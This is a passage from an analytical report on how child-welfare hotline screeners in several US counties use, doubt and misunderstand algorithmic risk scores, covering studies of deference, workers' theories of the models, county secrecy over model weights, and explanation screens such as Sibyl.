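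Screeners can't always tell whether they are seeing a risk or making a moral judgment. One Allegheny screener said she was often unsure when a house was dirty, and that the score could count for more in such cases. In a presentation on the Ada Lovelace Institute's website, Snow (2020) reported from a small study of children's services practitioners that more than a third were ignoring their tool, that deference to it was very uncommon, and that bias persisted. If workers seldom defer to a tool, they need some other check on their own judgment.

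In the Douglas County transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers criticise a score that matched their own view. Caseworkers brought up missing context when the score disagreed with them, and used it to explain the disagreement away. But a low score that supports closing a referral lacks the same context as a high score that weighs against closing it. The facts caseworkers cited may still have been true and important, but their selective use suggests that caseworkers were sometimes defending a decision the team had already made.

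Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the children, so they can't show whether the workers were right about cases like the jailed father's child. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had earlier examined decisions made when the tool displayed wrong scores, and suggested that workers caught these errors by checking the score against other information. Kawakami and colleagues found workers making that kind of check, which makes the explanation more plausible, but the researchers had no independent way to tell which scores were wrong.

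The workers had little way of knowing either. Kawakami and colleagues note that they got little feedback on decisions and their outcomes. Workers also chose to recall the cases of the jailed father and the visiting relative, and people are more likely to remember seeing something the computer missed than talking themselves out of a visit. A screener who wrongly attributed a report to a custody fight would probably find out only if somebody called again and she happened to see the new referral.

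## When the score changes a decision

To learn how often a score changes screeners' decisions, we need to know what they had decided before they saw it, not just their reasons for setting a score aside. The Douglas County transcripts are useful because the caseworkers discussed each referral aloud and reached a first view before anyone opened the score.

### Forty-one recorded meetings

Eiermann and colleagues gathered the transcripts soon after the county introduced the DCDA, as part of its randomised trial. The project filmed 52 RED team meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals, some of which went to teams with access to the score.

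Teams first looked up the parents' criminal justice records and the child's earlier contact with the agency, then read the new report and deliberated. Teams with access to the score opened it only after deliberating, and the county told them to consider it in the final decision. Referrals that arrived after 5 pm had no score, because the system ran once a day, at the close of business.

Referrals took 12.15 minutes on average, ranging from one minute to 40. Teams spent an average of about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on the first deliberation, which left less than two minutes for everything else, including any discussion of the score.

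The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so some may have consulted the score more dutifully than usual. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that the caseworkers censored themselves much, since the caseworkers chatted freely about their private lives between difficult cases.

### Scores that agree and scores in the middle

When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on. After one decision to screen out, they said the low score "makes sense" and "is nice." Another caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good."

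These caseworkers treated a matching score as a second opinion, but it was not fully independent of their own. The DCDA relies heavily on past child welfare records, and the team had just read the family's history in the same records. The score and the team's judgment will therefore often agree, even when those records are misleading.

Scores near the middle frustrated the teams. One team was undecided about a complicated referral, and the score was 8. A caseworker responded, "Which is probably about how we're feeling. It's like, eh?" Another said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." A third called such scores "useless." Under the rules, teams couldn't postpone a decision. They had to decide yes or no, and a score near the middle of the 20-point scale supported neither answer.

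But the chart beside the dial showed that a score of 8 meant a low risk, below 5 percent and close to the risk at 1. The undecided team could have taken this as a modest reason to close the referral. Instead it went by the score's position on the scale. Eiermann and colleagues never saw caseworkers discuss the percentages or agree on a level of risk above which they would investigate. The researchers suggest that caseworkers either overlooked the chart or thought the differences in the middle of the scale were too small to matter.

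Allegheny County's workers had similar trouble with scores of about 10 to 14, which Kawakami and colleagues found they generally disregarded. The AFST's display gives no percentages, so these workers had even less information to work with. One screener said that supervisors swore about "these yellow reports," named for the colour of the middle of the bar.

### Scores that disagree

Scores that contradicted the team's judgment got the most discussion. Caseworkers often guessed the score before looking at it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, and a colleague reported that the score was 15. The first caseworker asked whether the family had a history, was told it was "not too bad," and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." The caseworker chose their own estimate over the model's, and the only new information they had was a colleague's loose summary of the file.

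More often, the team looked for a reason the model had gone wrong, such as old records or a missing detail from the call. One caseworker was surprised by a score but said "it doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily."

Teams were sometimes plainly right to set a score aside. In one referral, a child had been hurt in an altercation with their mother, and a caseworker said the team would assign it for investigation regardless of the score. The caseworker guessed that without the family's earlier records the score "would be a 1," because the DCDA had no information about the injury. A reported injury can justify an investigation without a forecast.

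Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score reversed a decision. One alleged physical abuse but lacked crucial information, and the team had decided to screen it out. The score was 16, and a caseworker then pressed the others to reconsider: "The only thing that is keeping me on the fence is the lacerations." A colleague replied that the cuts could have come from scratching. The first caseworker answered that "they can't rule it out," and the team changed its decision.

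The other referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had screened it out because the child already had an open referral, but then saw a score of 20. One caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable," and thought somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation.

Neither team learned anything new about the child from the score. They already knew about the lacerations and the open referral, but the high score made them reconsider a doubt they had passed over. Both teams also changed their decision in favour of investigating. A high score can make closing a referral feel riskier, while a low score gives a team less protection if it turns out to be wrong.

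Haim and Vaithianathan found weak evidence that the top of the scale also matters most in their western county, where screeners saw a colour and a risk category beside the score. They compared referrals with underlying probabilities just below and just above each category boundary, assuming the referrals were otherwise alike. Crossing from orange to red, or from "high" to "very high," raised both screen-ins and formal investigations. Most other boundaries made no difference. But crossing from "very low" to "low" reduced screen-ins, which is hard to explain as a response to higher risk, so the orange-to-red result could also be chance.

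### What the regression can rule out

Eiermann and colleagues also tested statistically whether decisions followed the scores. They used a logit regression, which relates the odds of a decision to a number. If p is the chance that a team screens a referral in and s is its score, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βs

Here β is the change in the log-odds of a screen-in for each extra point of score. The researchers estimated β at −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04, and so found no significant association. They took this as confirmation that the scores rarely led caseworkers to reconsider.

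The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for β of about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. Over a ten-point increase in score, that allows the odds of a screen-in to fall to roughly 0.4 times their starting value or rise to 1.8 times. If teams screened in half of the referrals that scored 5, the interval would allow them to screen in anywhere from 27 to 64 percent of those that scored 15. A very strong link between score and decision is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

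Eiermann and colleagues don't report how many referrals the regression included, or whether it included those whose teams saw no score. A score can't have changed the decision of a team that didn't see it. If half of the referrals had no visible score, and decisions on those were unrelated to the score, the combined estimate would be about half the true slope among teams that did see it.

Even a regression on the visible scores alone would not isolate their influence, because teams that never opened the score might still screen in more high-scoring families after reading much of the same history. A better test would compare how steeply screen-in rates rise with the score for teams with and without access to it, which random assignment made possible. According to Eiermann and colleagues' summary, the larger trial found that access made caseworkers slightly more likely to screen in high-risk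 referrals, which is the same direction as the two reversals.

The transcripts are therefore better evidence than the regression. They show many instances of caseworkers seeing a score and keeping their decision. But the researchers don't say how many of the 207 referrals had a visible score, so we can't calculate a rate from the two reversals.

### What Allegheny's screeners said and did

Some Allegheny screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that the score never affected them. One said, "I decide whatever I think," and another reported hating the tool.

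A third screener said they had never changed a recommendation because of a score. But during the same study, a researcher watched this screener prepare to screen a referral out, see a high score and recommend screening it in. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it." The score was below the threshold for the county's default rule, so the screener was free to recommend screening it out.

The screener may have forgotten earlier cases like this one, or may not have counted it as a change of mind. People say "I have to" when they are complying with something, and a screener can comply while still believing that the referral doesn't need a visit. If so, the statement was true of the screener's judgment but not of the recommendation, which is what matters for the family.

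Other workers readily said the score helped. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners used it when they were unsure. One of these screeners relied on it more "if you're in a hurry." One supervisor described starting with "something iffy," seeing a high score and concluding that "definitely it should be assigned." Another supervisor found the score useful for reports of physical discipline, which are often not straightforward.

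Counting reversals misses this kind of influence. The supervisor with the "iffy" referral had no firm decision to reverse, but the score could still settle the matter. Similarly, a score of 16 could more easily sway the screener with the hungry seven-year-old if she is undecided than if she has already decided that the grandmother's help is enough. If she was undecided, she may later remember the decision as entirely her own.

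The workers wanted help with uncertain referrals, but a middling score gave them none. The score could tip an uncertain decision mainly when it was near one end of the scale.

### The fear of deference

Virginia Eubanks, an early critic of the AFST, expected its influence to be much stronger. She spent a year reporting on the tool for her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* and talked to the officials who ran it. Kawakami and colleagues list her among the researchers who worried that workers would rely too heavily on such tools' recommendations. Notes for a course at the City University of New York summarise a passage in her book as the tool "training" the intake workers, which means screeners gradually learn to judge families more in line with its scores.

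Allegheny County objected to a magazine extract from Eubanks's book, including its claim that a high enough score "automatically triggers" an investigation. Eubanks (2018) defended the phrase, replying that the investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor overrides it. She was also troubled by a journalist's report that screeners and supervisors would have less discretion. So part of her concern was about office rules, which can make workers follow a score whether or not they trust it.

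Eubanks's reply also contains evidence that staff did not simply defer to the score. She cites the county's figure that, early in the tool's use, staff screened out 30 percent of the cases in the highest-risk group. She read this as a sign that the tool made too many errors, but it also means that supervisors went against the highest-risk scores in those cases.

Later research by Kawakami and colleagues supports some of what she saw. They say they also found that workers learned from experience to predict the tool's scores, often accurately. The Douglas County teams tried to guess scores too, but had less success with the case that scored 15.

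A paper co-written by Chouldechova (2022) found that after a child maltreatment hotline introduced a screening tool, workers' decisions moved closer to its assessments. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared hotline workers by experience and found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. As experienced screeners leave, an office could come to follow the score more closely even if no individual screener changes how they decide.

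Closer alignment doesn't prove that workers defer to the score, though. A default rule can also produce it, as can a tool that prompts workers to read a family's history more carefully. New workers may also rely on records because they have less practice at judging a caller. Workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* caught wrong scores, which they wouldn't have done if they had followed the score blindly.

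There is little evidence from either county that screeners simply let the model decide. The Douglas County teams mostly kept their own decisions. There is somewhat more evidence of deference in Allegheny, where one screener followed a score while denying its influence. But that screener's "I have to" sounds more like obeying the office than trusting the algorithm.

### Why one office might follow the score more than another

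The gap between the two counties may be smaller than it looks. If the score changed one of the seven recommendations that Kawakami and colleagues watched, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 60 percent. The Douglas County rate could easily lie in that range. Still, the offices differ in ways that could affect how much a score matters.

Douglas County and Allegheny differ partly in how far workers have committed to a decision before they see the score. In Douglas County, caseworkers had already argued for a decision in front of colleagues, and changing it meant saying so aloud. An Allegheny screener has also gone through the call and the records, but she may not have told anyone what she thinks, and she can change her recommendation before she writes it down. Showing the score last keeps it from influencing workers' initial judgment, but it also means they have a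 position to defend when they see it.

In Northampton County, supervisors received a score alongside the standard case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation there of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. This fits the idea that a score has more influence when workers see it while forming a view. But the timing may not explain the result, because these supervisors were deciding which child protection cases needed closer scrutiny, not whether to investigate a call.

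Group discussion could also weaken a score's influence, since each member can offer a reason to dismiss it and the team needs only one that sounds convincing. Haim and Vaithianathan see group meetings as a safeguard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. A group can also work the other way, as when one caseworker's unease about lacerations persuaded the rest. Allegheny's workers are also less isolated than the official procedure suggests. They sit close together in an open office, and a supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that they briefly discuss a score of 19 when the allegations don't seem to justify it.

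A rule attached to the score seems the most likely explanation for the Allegheny screener's behaviour, since the screener acted as if the county's default for the highest scores also applied to a lower one. Workers there also felt pressure from management not to disagree with the score too often. Douglas County had no such rule, but one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to screen out "because of the score." Workers may expect to have to justify ignoring a score even when it is only advisory.

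Haim and Vaithianathan studied teams with an optional score and no rule, and reported modest effects that faded. They compared morning teams, which could display the score, with afternoon teams, which couldn't. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent. A serious weakness of the study is that the researchers couldn't check whether this gap existed before the launch, because the county's earlier records didn't reliably separate the two sessions.

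Their explanation of why the effect faded is still worth considering, because recorded use of the tool seemed to rise as its effect shrank. They suggest that teams had either absorbed the tool's lessons or learned to look at the score without changing their decisions. They see a dilemma for agencies, because an optional score may end up changing nothing, but agencies may need a rule if they want the score to change decisions reliably.

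None of these studies varied the order, the size of the group or the rule while holding the rest constant. The counties also differed in how long workers had used the tool. The Douglas County recordings date from the tool's first months there, while Allegheny's workers had used theirs for a long time and believed they disagreed with it less than before.

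## What screeners believe about the model, and where they are wrong

Most of the Allegheny County workers whom Kawakami and colleagues observed knew very little about how the AFST produced a score, despite years of using it. One screener asked the interviewer which facts about a family the tool used. Workers remembered basic training, years earlier, in how to run the tool and view the result, but few could remember anyone officially explaining which records count, or how much.

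Screeners who want to set a score aside need some idea of what produced it, so they developed their own theories. These theories can be wrong about which records the model uses, whether each record raises or lowers the score and by how much, or what the score means.

### What staff learned at the start

The county trained its screeners before the launch. According to *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation by Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm the county hired, the course covered how to generate and interpret a score, how predictive risk models work, and what to do at each step of a referral. Staff also practised on sample cases.

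When the consultants surveyed the 21 screeners in September 2016, 16 replied, and 11 of them said the training had prepared them somewhat or very well. Of the 18 screeners who replied to the 2017 follow-up, 17 said they understood what the score predicts, and 16 said they understood the content of the data sources behind it.

Of the 18 screeners, 11 were confident in the research behind the tool, but only nine were confident that it could assess risk accurately. All 18 said they had gotten scores that seemed inaccurate for the family, 13 of them occasionally, two a moderate amount of the time, and three rarely. Nine said they would tell a supervisor about such a score, and three said they would go back to the records.

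It is hard to reconcile the 16 screeners who said they understood the data sources with the workers Kawakami and colleagues met. The survey asked screeners to rate their own understanding and didn't test it, which probably explains part of the difference. A screener can also know that the model uses jail records without knowing which ones. The staff had changed too. Five of the nine screeners in the later study had used the tool for as long as they had worked there, so they had probably missed the launch training. Those who took the 2016 course had learned about a model that the county later replaced twice.

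In 2016, one of the county's own analysts told the consultants that the score was not about the current allegations, and that this "needs to be said often because people forget." The evaluation contradicts the analyst, describing the score as taking account of the current allegation. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the analyst was right about the version then in use.

Eiermann and colleagues report that every RED team caseworker in Douglas County took a mandatory three-hour training. It explained that the score came from past child welfare referrals and public benefit records, used nothing from the current report, and did not oblige the team to do anything. It left out the technical details. Some caseworkers later admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. Usually one person in the room could explain what the scores meant, and the others relied on that colleague or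 guessed.

### Working out the model from its scores

Allegheny's screeners made a game of reading a family's history, guessing the score, and then running the tool to see who was right. Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners get good at this with practice. But a guess can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. If families with long histories of public assistance also tend to have many past referrals, a screener who wrongly thinks the assistance raises the score will often guess well and never discover the mistake.

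Workers also learned from one another in their open office, where, as one screener put it, "I hear everything." When a score was surprising, several people would try to explain it together, which could correct a wrong theory or spread it.

Workers came closest to experimenting with the tool when they ran a referral without one relative, noted the score, then added the relative and ran it again. One screener described a referral about a mother with no history at the agency. Adding the father made it an automatic screen-in, and the screener thought this was because he had children with other women who had long histories there.

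This method answers one question well, namely what adding this person does to this family's score. It is much less useful for finding out why. The second version of the model computes a weighted sum for each child,

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₂₆x₁₂₆

where each x is a fact from the records and each β is its weight. Adding a father changes several of these facts at once. He may change the number of parents on the referral, the months that parents have spent in the county jail, and the number of cases the agency has opened on them. The total change is

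Δz = Σ βⱼΔxⱼ

and the worker sees only its effect on the final score. Nothing on the screen shows how much of it came from the jail record and how much from the old cases.

The worker also can't tell from the final score how much z changed, because the same change can move one family by four points on the ranked scale and another by one. And when a referral meets the high-risk rule, the screen shows a message instead of a number, so the worker can't tell how far past the threshold the father moved the family.

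Screeners sometimes got a better test of their theories by chance. During the researchers' visit, one screener said that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then re-ran an existing case with an old truancy allegation and new allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse, and the score went up. This is evidence against the screener's theory, but it isn't conclusive, because the new allegations may have come with a new referral, and the higher count of recent referrals could have raised the score.

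### The beliefs and the documented models

Checking the workers' theories requires a description of the model they used. For Allegheny, the most detailed description is the April 2019 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues on the second version. It lists the variables but not their weights, which the county releases on request, so the directions of the variables' effects given below come from Kawakami and colleagues. For Douglas County, the relevant model is Version I, which *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, 2019) describes as live in January 2020.

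| Belief | What the documentation shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny: more past referrals raise the score | Counts of past referrals are inputs, with a positive weight | Broadly right |
| Allegheny: more people on the referral raise it | More parents and alleged perpetrators raise it, but the number of children has a negative weight | Right for adults, doubtful for children |
| Allegheny: welfare records count | The first version used records of cash and food assistance; the second dropped them in late 2018 | Out of date |
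| Allegheny: the allegation has no effect | The first version ignored it; the second added broad categories in late 2018 | Out of date |
| Allegheny: younger children score higher | Infants, toddlers and preschool children get more weight than teenagers | Largely right |
| Douglas County: parents' criminal records count | Version I used child welfare and public benefit records, and no criminal records of parents | Wrong |

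The Allegheny comparison is less exact than the table suggests. The county had moved to a third version of the model in July 2019, before the researchers arrived. Some of the weights that Kawakami and colleagues quote also seem to belong to the first version. They give separate weights for substance abuse and neurotic disorders, but the second version dropped most behavioural health fields and kept only general ones, such as whether a person had any treatment history. They also give a negative weight for the number of children aged 3 to 18, but the second version has no such count, only a marker for exactly three children who are not alleged victims and another variable for infants. The documentation is therefore better evidence of which records the model used than of whether each one raised or lowered the score.

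Two of the mistaken beliefs in Allegheny were correct until late 2018. A screener who learned in 2016 that the allegation doesn't count was right until the model changed. The county gave the second version a new display to signal that the model was new and improved, but the display didn't show which inputs had changed. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the county added the allegation categories because workers wanted them. At least three of those workers later doubted that the allegation had much effect.

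The belief about welfare is also closer to the truth than the table makes it look. The second version still included a poverty rate, presumably for the area where the family lived, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had paid for the child's birth. A supervisor who said that public assistance drove the score was wrong about the specific records, but the broader suspicion that the model used signs of poverty was correct. The published list doesn't show how much those signs affected the score.

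Workers who thought large families score higher had good reason to, even if the number of children has a negative weight, because the screen shows only the highest score among the children. Suppose two children score 9 and 12, so the screen shows 12. The screener then adds a baby who scores 16. The negative weight might lower the older children's scores to 8 and 11, but the displayed score still rises to 16. The screener is right that adding a child raised the displayed score, but wrong if she thinks it rose because the model gives children in larger families higher scores.

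Another screener worried that a niece with three children by three fathers would score high, even though the screener considered her a good mother. That worry had some basis, because the model's second version has a marker for referrals that name more than two parents, and each father would add his own jail and child welfare records.

Some workers also wondered whether the model used race directly, because families from disadvantaged racial groups seemed to get higher scores. The county left race out of the first version after its researchers found that including it did not significantly improve accuracy, and race isn't on the second version's list of variables. Other variables can still be related to race, so the pattern workers thought they saw could be real.

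Screeners could not have guessed some of the other inputs. The second version used the father's age when the child was born, whether the mother smoked before pregnancy, and whether the current referral arrived in the morning. One screener wondered whether dead relatives could affect a score, which seems less strange given that the model used the time of day.

In Douglas County the confusion came from the word "priors," which teams used for both the parents' court records and the children's past contact with the agency. The model used only the second. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* page lists the model's data sources as child welfare and public welfare eligibility systems. Caseworkers had heard much the same in training, but they still expected a parent's criminal history to raise the score.

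Each group's mistaken belief would have been correct in the other county. The second version of Allegheny's model used parents' jail records but not public assistance records, while Douglas County's model used public benefits records but not parents' criminal records. A caseworker who moved between the two offices, or read about the better-known Allegheny tool, could easily be wrong about which records the local model used.

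### What workers thought the number meant

A worker who knew every input to the model would still be unsure how to interpret a score of 16. One Douglas County caseworker explained a high score by saying that "there's a lot of risk factors," which treats the score as a count of bad facts about the family. But some facts weigh much more than others, and some lower the score, so a family with two heavily weighted facts can score higher than a family with ten minor ones.

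Other caseworkers thought that if a child had died in the family, the score had to be high, and that a low score would mean the tool had a problem. But whether a death should raise the score depends on how often removals followed such deaths in the data. Caseworkers who expected the score to measure seriousness could therefore think the tool was faulty when it was working as designed.

In 2016, a staff member in Allegheny told the evaluators that the tool's definition of "risk" needed clarifying. Most screeners may have learned it by 2017, when nearly all said in a survey that they understood what the score predicts. The definition is easier to learn than the tool's list of inputs, which changes.

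### How a belief changes a decision

Suppose the screener handling the hungry seven-year-old's referral knows that his mother gets food assistance, and believes this is why the referral scored 16. The screener doesn't think a family should be investigated for being poor, so she ignores the score. In the second version of the model, however, food assistance added nothing to the score. The score may have come from the boyfriend's time in jail or the two earlier referrals, which she might have taken seriously if she had known.

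Kawakami and colleagues found that workers often justified disagreeing with a score by pointing to a family's involvement with public services. One supervisor called public assistance and past crime the "driving factor" behind high scores, and said that neither meant a child was being maltreated. The researchers don't report a referral that someone closed because of a mistaken belief about benefits.

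The Douglas County mistake may be more dangerous when the score is low. Imagine a father with several convictions for violence and no history at the agency. The model has no data on the convictions, so the child scores 3. A team that believes the score includes them may conclude that the father's record adds little risk. The team should instead consider the convictions alongside the score, because the model lacked them. The same false belief could also lead a team to dismiss a high score as a reflection of the father's record, when the record did not affect it.

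A correct belief about the model can also cause problems. One Allegheny participant knew that allegation types affected the score and did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" if they would raise it unfairly. Calls rarely fit neatly into categories, and deciding whether a messy kitchen counts as "neglect" takes judgment, so this is far from inventing data. But the worker was choosing categories partly for their effect on the score, which makes the score a less independent check on the worker's own opinion.

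Leaving out a category can also affect later scores. The second version of the model counted all allegations about the child over the previous year and the number of earlier referrals in some categories, such as caregiver substance abuse. If a screener leaves a true allegation off the first referral, the model has less information when somebody calls again in six months.

### A score that fell from 14 to 7

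One supervisor ran the same referral several times and saw the score change for no visible reason. Once it dropped from 14 to 7, which moved the referral from moderate to low risk on the county's coloured bar.

Kawakami and colleagues don't explain the change. A model of this type has no randomness once its developers have set the weights, so the same inputs should give the same score. Either an input changed without the supervisor noticing, or the software made an error.

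An input could change unseen in several ways. The second version often sets a variable to zero when the data behind it are missing, so a failure to retrieve one person's records could lower the score. It could also change which child the score belongs to. If the two-year-old sister scores 16 and her brother 9, and the software can't retrieve her records, the screen may show his 9 instead of her 16. The tool had similar problems in its first months. Duplicate or missing identification numbers for people on a referral affected the scores, and the county corrected the fault in November 2016, according to Hornby Zeller Associates.

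The ranking can also make a small change in estimated risk look large. If Allegheny's probabilities are close together at the lower scores, as Douglas County's are, a small change in a referral's probability could move it several places.

The supervisor could not tell which of these explanations was right. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable or oversensitive, and one screener compared using it without knowing its data to "religious faith." Their distrust seems reasonable, because even if the explanation is harmless, someone who watches a score halve on its own has no reason to assume so.

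### Why the county withheld the details

The county deliberately limited what it told staff about the model. Kawakami and colleagues report that the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood the model would manipulate its inputs to get the score they wanted. The fear is plausible, especially because a default rule applies at a score of 18. A screener who thinks a family doesn't need a visit, and knows exactly how each entry affects the score, could try to keep it below 18.

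Outsiders could learn much more about the model than the staff had been taught. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) is a public web page about the tool and its versions. The documentation for the first version (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) and the report on the second each include an appendix of the variables. Any screener with a free hour could have read them, so the policy kept the information mainly from workers who didn't know where to look or didn't have time.

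It is hard to say how much manipulation the policy prevented. It didn't stop the worker who held back on allegations, but that was one person out of thirteen, and more might have done the same if the county had given them the weights. Kawakami and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether the policy achieved its aim.

Because the model's workings were kept secret, workers based their decisions on guesses about it, some of which were years out of date. Several said they could judge better when to trust the score if they knew how it worked, and one said they would take more notice of it. In its 2024 brief, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted that staff had little understanding of how the tool calculates scores, despite their training, and that this had helped to undermine their trust. Workers also distrusted the tool because they objected to the two-year forecast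 and to pressure from management, so a full explanation might not have won them over.

The fear of manipulation also applies to only a few of the inputs. The tool takes most of its data automatically from records that a screener can't change. If she learns that a mother's smoking before pregnancy counts, she can't use that to change the score, because the answer is already in the birth record. She can mainly influence the allegation categories and the list of people on the referral. Secrecy makes the most sense for those inputs, but workers had already learned by running the tool twice how an extra relative could change a score.

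## Attempts to explain the score to screeners

The Allegheny workers who had been guessing at the model's inputs wanted to see the main factors behind a score and how much each one counted. They wondered how much a particular person, such as a relative who plays no part in the child's life, had added to it. One screener wanted to see what score a family would get if a record were left out of the calculation. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) turned such requests into designs for a new screen and showed them to hotline workers.

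Screeners in Colorado had much the same wish. One team there told researchers, "Wish we knew how we got to the score."

### Building explanations with a Colorado county

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes explanation screens that the researchers designed with child welfare staff in Larimer County, Colorado. One of the researchers, Vaithianathan, led the development of the county's score. The county's model was a lasso regression with 461 inputs. Allegheny's model was also a lasso regression, and it predicted the same outcome on the same scale.

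In December 2019 the researchers spent two days watching screening teams work without the score. A team discussed each case for five to ten minutes and needed only the last minute or two to decide. The teams spent much of the time listing "risk factors," such as a very young child, and "protective factors," such as a trusted adult nearby, and weighing them against each other. A bare number doesn't fit easily into that kind of discussion. Zytek told MIT News that being handed a number from 1 to 20 and told to work with it "can be a bit challenging."

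Nineteen screeners and supervisors then split into three teams, and each team decided on seven to nine real past referrals with the score in front of them. The researchers identified four problems. Teams tended to ignore a score that went against their intuition. When they did take a disagreement with the score seriously, they had no clear way to resolve it, though one team went back to the family's history to look for the cause. They weren't sure what the score meant, and they worried that some colleagues would look at it and stop thinking.

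Zytek and colleagues also considered whether the score might be predicting something unhelpful. They ruled this out because the developers had designed the model to provide relevant information, but that reasoning relies on the developers' intentions. Allegheny's screeners had objected that removal within two years was the wrong outcome to predict, and adding an explanation screen can't resolve that objection.

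The researchers drew up five displays:

- a list of the factors behind one child's score, with a bar for how much each raised or lowered it
- a "sandbox" where the user changes up to four factors and sees the new score
- a timeline of past cases with similar records
- a ranking of the factors that matter most to the model overall
- a summary of past children who had a given score, including the percentage whom the agency removed

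Screeners liked the first most. They thought the overall ranking and the summary of past children held too much information for a live decision but could be useful in training. They also worried that colleagues would read the sandbox as advice. For instance, if drug treatment raises a mother's score, deleting the treatment record lowers it, but leaving treatment would hardly make her child safer. The model captures which records tend to precede removals, but not what would happen if somebody changed them.

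### How a score divides into contributions

The bars are simplest to understand in a small linear model. Suppose a model starts at −3 and adds 0.2 for each past referral, 0.5 if the child is under three, and 0.6 if an adult in the home was in jail in the past year. For the two-year-old sister of the hungry seven-year-old, with two past referrals and a mother's boyfriend who was recently in jail, the sum is

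−3 + (0.2 × 2) + 0.5 + 0.6 = −1.5

For an average referred child, suppose the sum is −2.24. The explanation has to account for the difference of 0.74. Zytek and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on game theory that shares out a prediction among the model's inputs. In a linear model whose inputs are treated as independent, it gives each factor its weight times the child's distance from the average:

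contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

| Factor | Weight | This child | Average child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past referrals | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −0.20 |
| Child under three | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.40 |
| Adult recently in jail | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.54 |
| Total | | | | +0.74 |

If the model converts its sums to probabilities as a logistic regression does, the child's risk of removal is about 18 percent, compared with about 10 percent for a child with the average sum. Because the model adds the contributions together, the software could also group them by person and show a screener how much of the score came from the boyfriend.

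Each past referral raises the score, but the bar in this example shows the girl's two referrals lowering it, because the bar compares her with the average referred child, who has more. If the screener deletes both referrals in the sandbox, the sum falls by a further 0.4, because the sandbox compares her with a child who has none. Both displays are correct, but a screener with ten minutes for the case could easily conclude that the software is broken.

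The Larimer model had one input for a child's age and others for age groups, so an age group could have a long bar while age itself had none. The researchers merged such inputs and added up their contributions. Another screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the score a lot, "which I can't imagine is protective." Perhaps parents with incomplete records tend to have had little contact with the agency, and their children entered care less often. If so, the bar would describe the model accurately but would still be a poor reason to feel reassured about the child.

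### What the screeners did with Sibyl

The researchers tested four of the displays. Some of Larimer's screeners had first asked to see similar cases, but the researchers left that display out because the screeners said their office discourages deciding one case by its resemblance to another. The screeners feared that such comparisons would lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

Thirteen Larimer screeners and twelve data or social scientists with no screening experience took part. Each person watched a short video about the tool, then read up to seven referrals with a score and the explanation screens, decided whether to investigate, and answered questions. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and the others 75. Screeners called the list of contributions helpful in 91.8 percent of their analyses, the summary of past children in 20.5 percent, and the sandbox in 16.4 percent. Nobody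 in either group picked the overall ranking as helpful.

The tool opened on the list of contributions, which probably helped the list. But the gap is large, and the earlier interviews had suggested the same result.

In 41 responses, screeners explained why they had trusted a score at least moderately. In ten of them, they said the score matched their own intuition, and in three, they said the explanation did. Five mentioned how many factors the page listed, for example "very few risk factors." These are weak reasons for trust. Screeners who had little trust in a score gave better reasons, such as that the model had missed something important about the case.

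The non-experts, who were less able to judge the cases, reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of them, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One participant wrote that the score had served as a justification for closing a referral "without exploring in detail all the factors," so showing an explanation on the screen doesn't ensure that anybody reads it.

Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether screeners made better decisions. To protect privacy, they had paired real callers' accounts with artificial family records, so the resulting cases had no real outcomes. This pairing may also explain why some screeners complained of discrepancies between the referral and the tool.

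### What Allegheny's workers thought of ten designs

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed twelve screeners and supervisors about ten possible changes to the AFST, seven of them with sketches. The workers took part during their shifts and some ran out of time, so most of the designs were discussed by four to nine people each.

The most popular design let workers add or remove factors and people and recalculate the score. All eight who saw it expected it to help. The rules required them to include dead relatives and others with no bearing on the child's safety, and they wanted to leave these people out. A supervisor wanted to adjust the score for a father who "went to jail 10 years ago" and had since turned his life around.

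Removing his record wouldn't quite do that, because the model would then estimate the risk for a family whose father had never been in jail. A reformed father's risk may fall somewhere between that estimate and the original. The adjusted score would also partly reflect the worker's opinion. The workers saw some of this danger and suggested showing supervisors both scores and requiring whoever changed the original to write down why.

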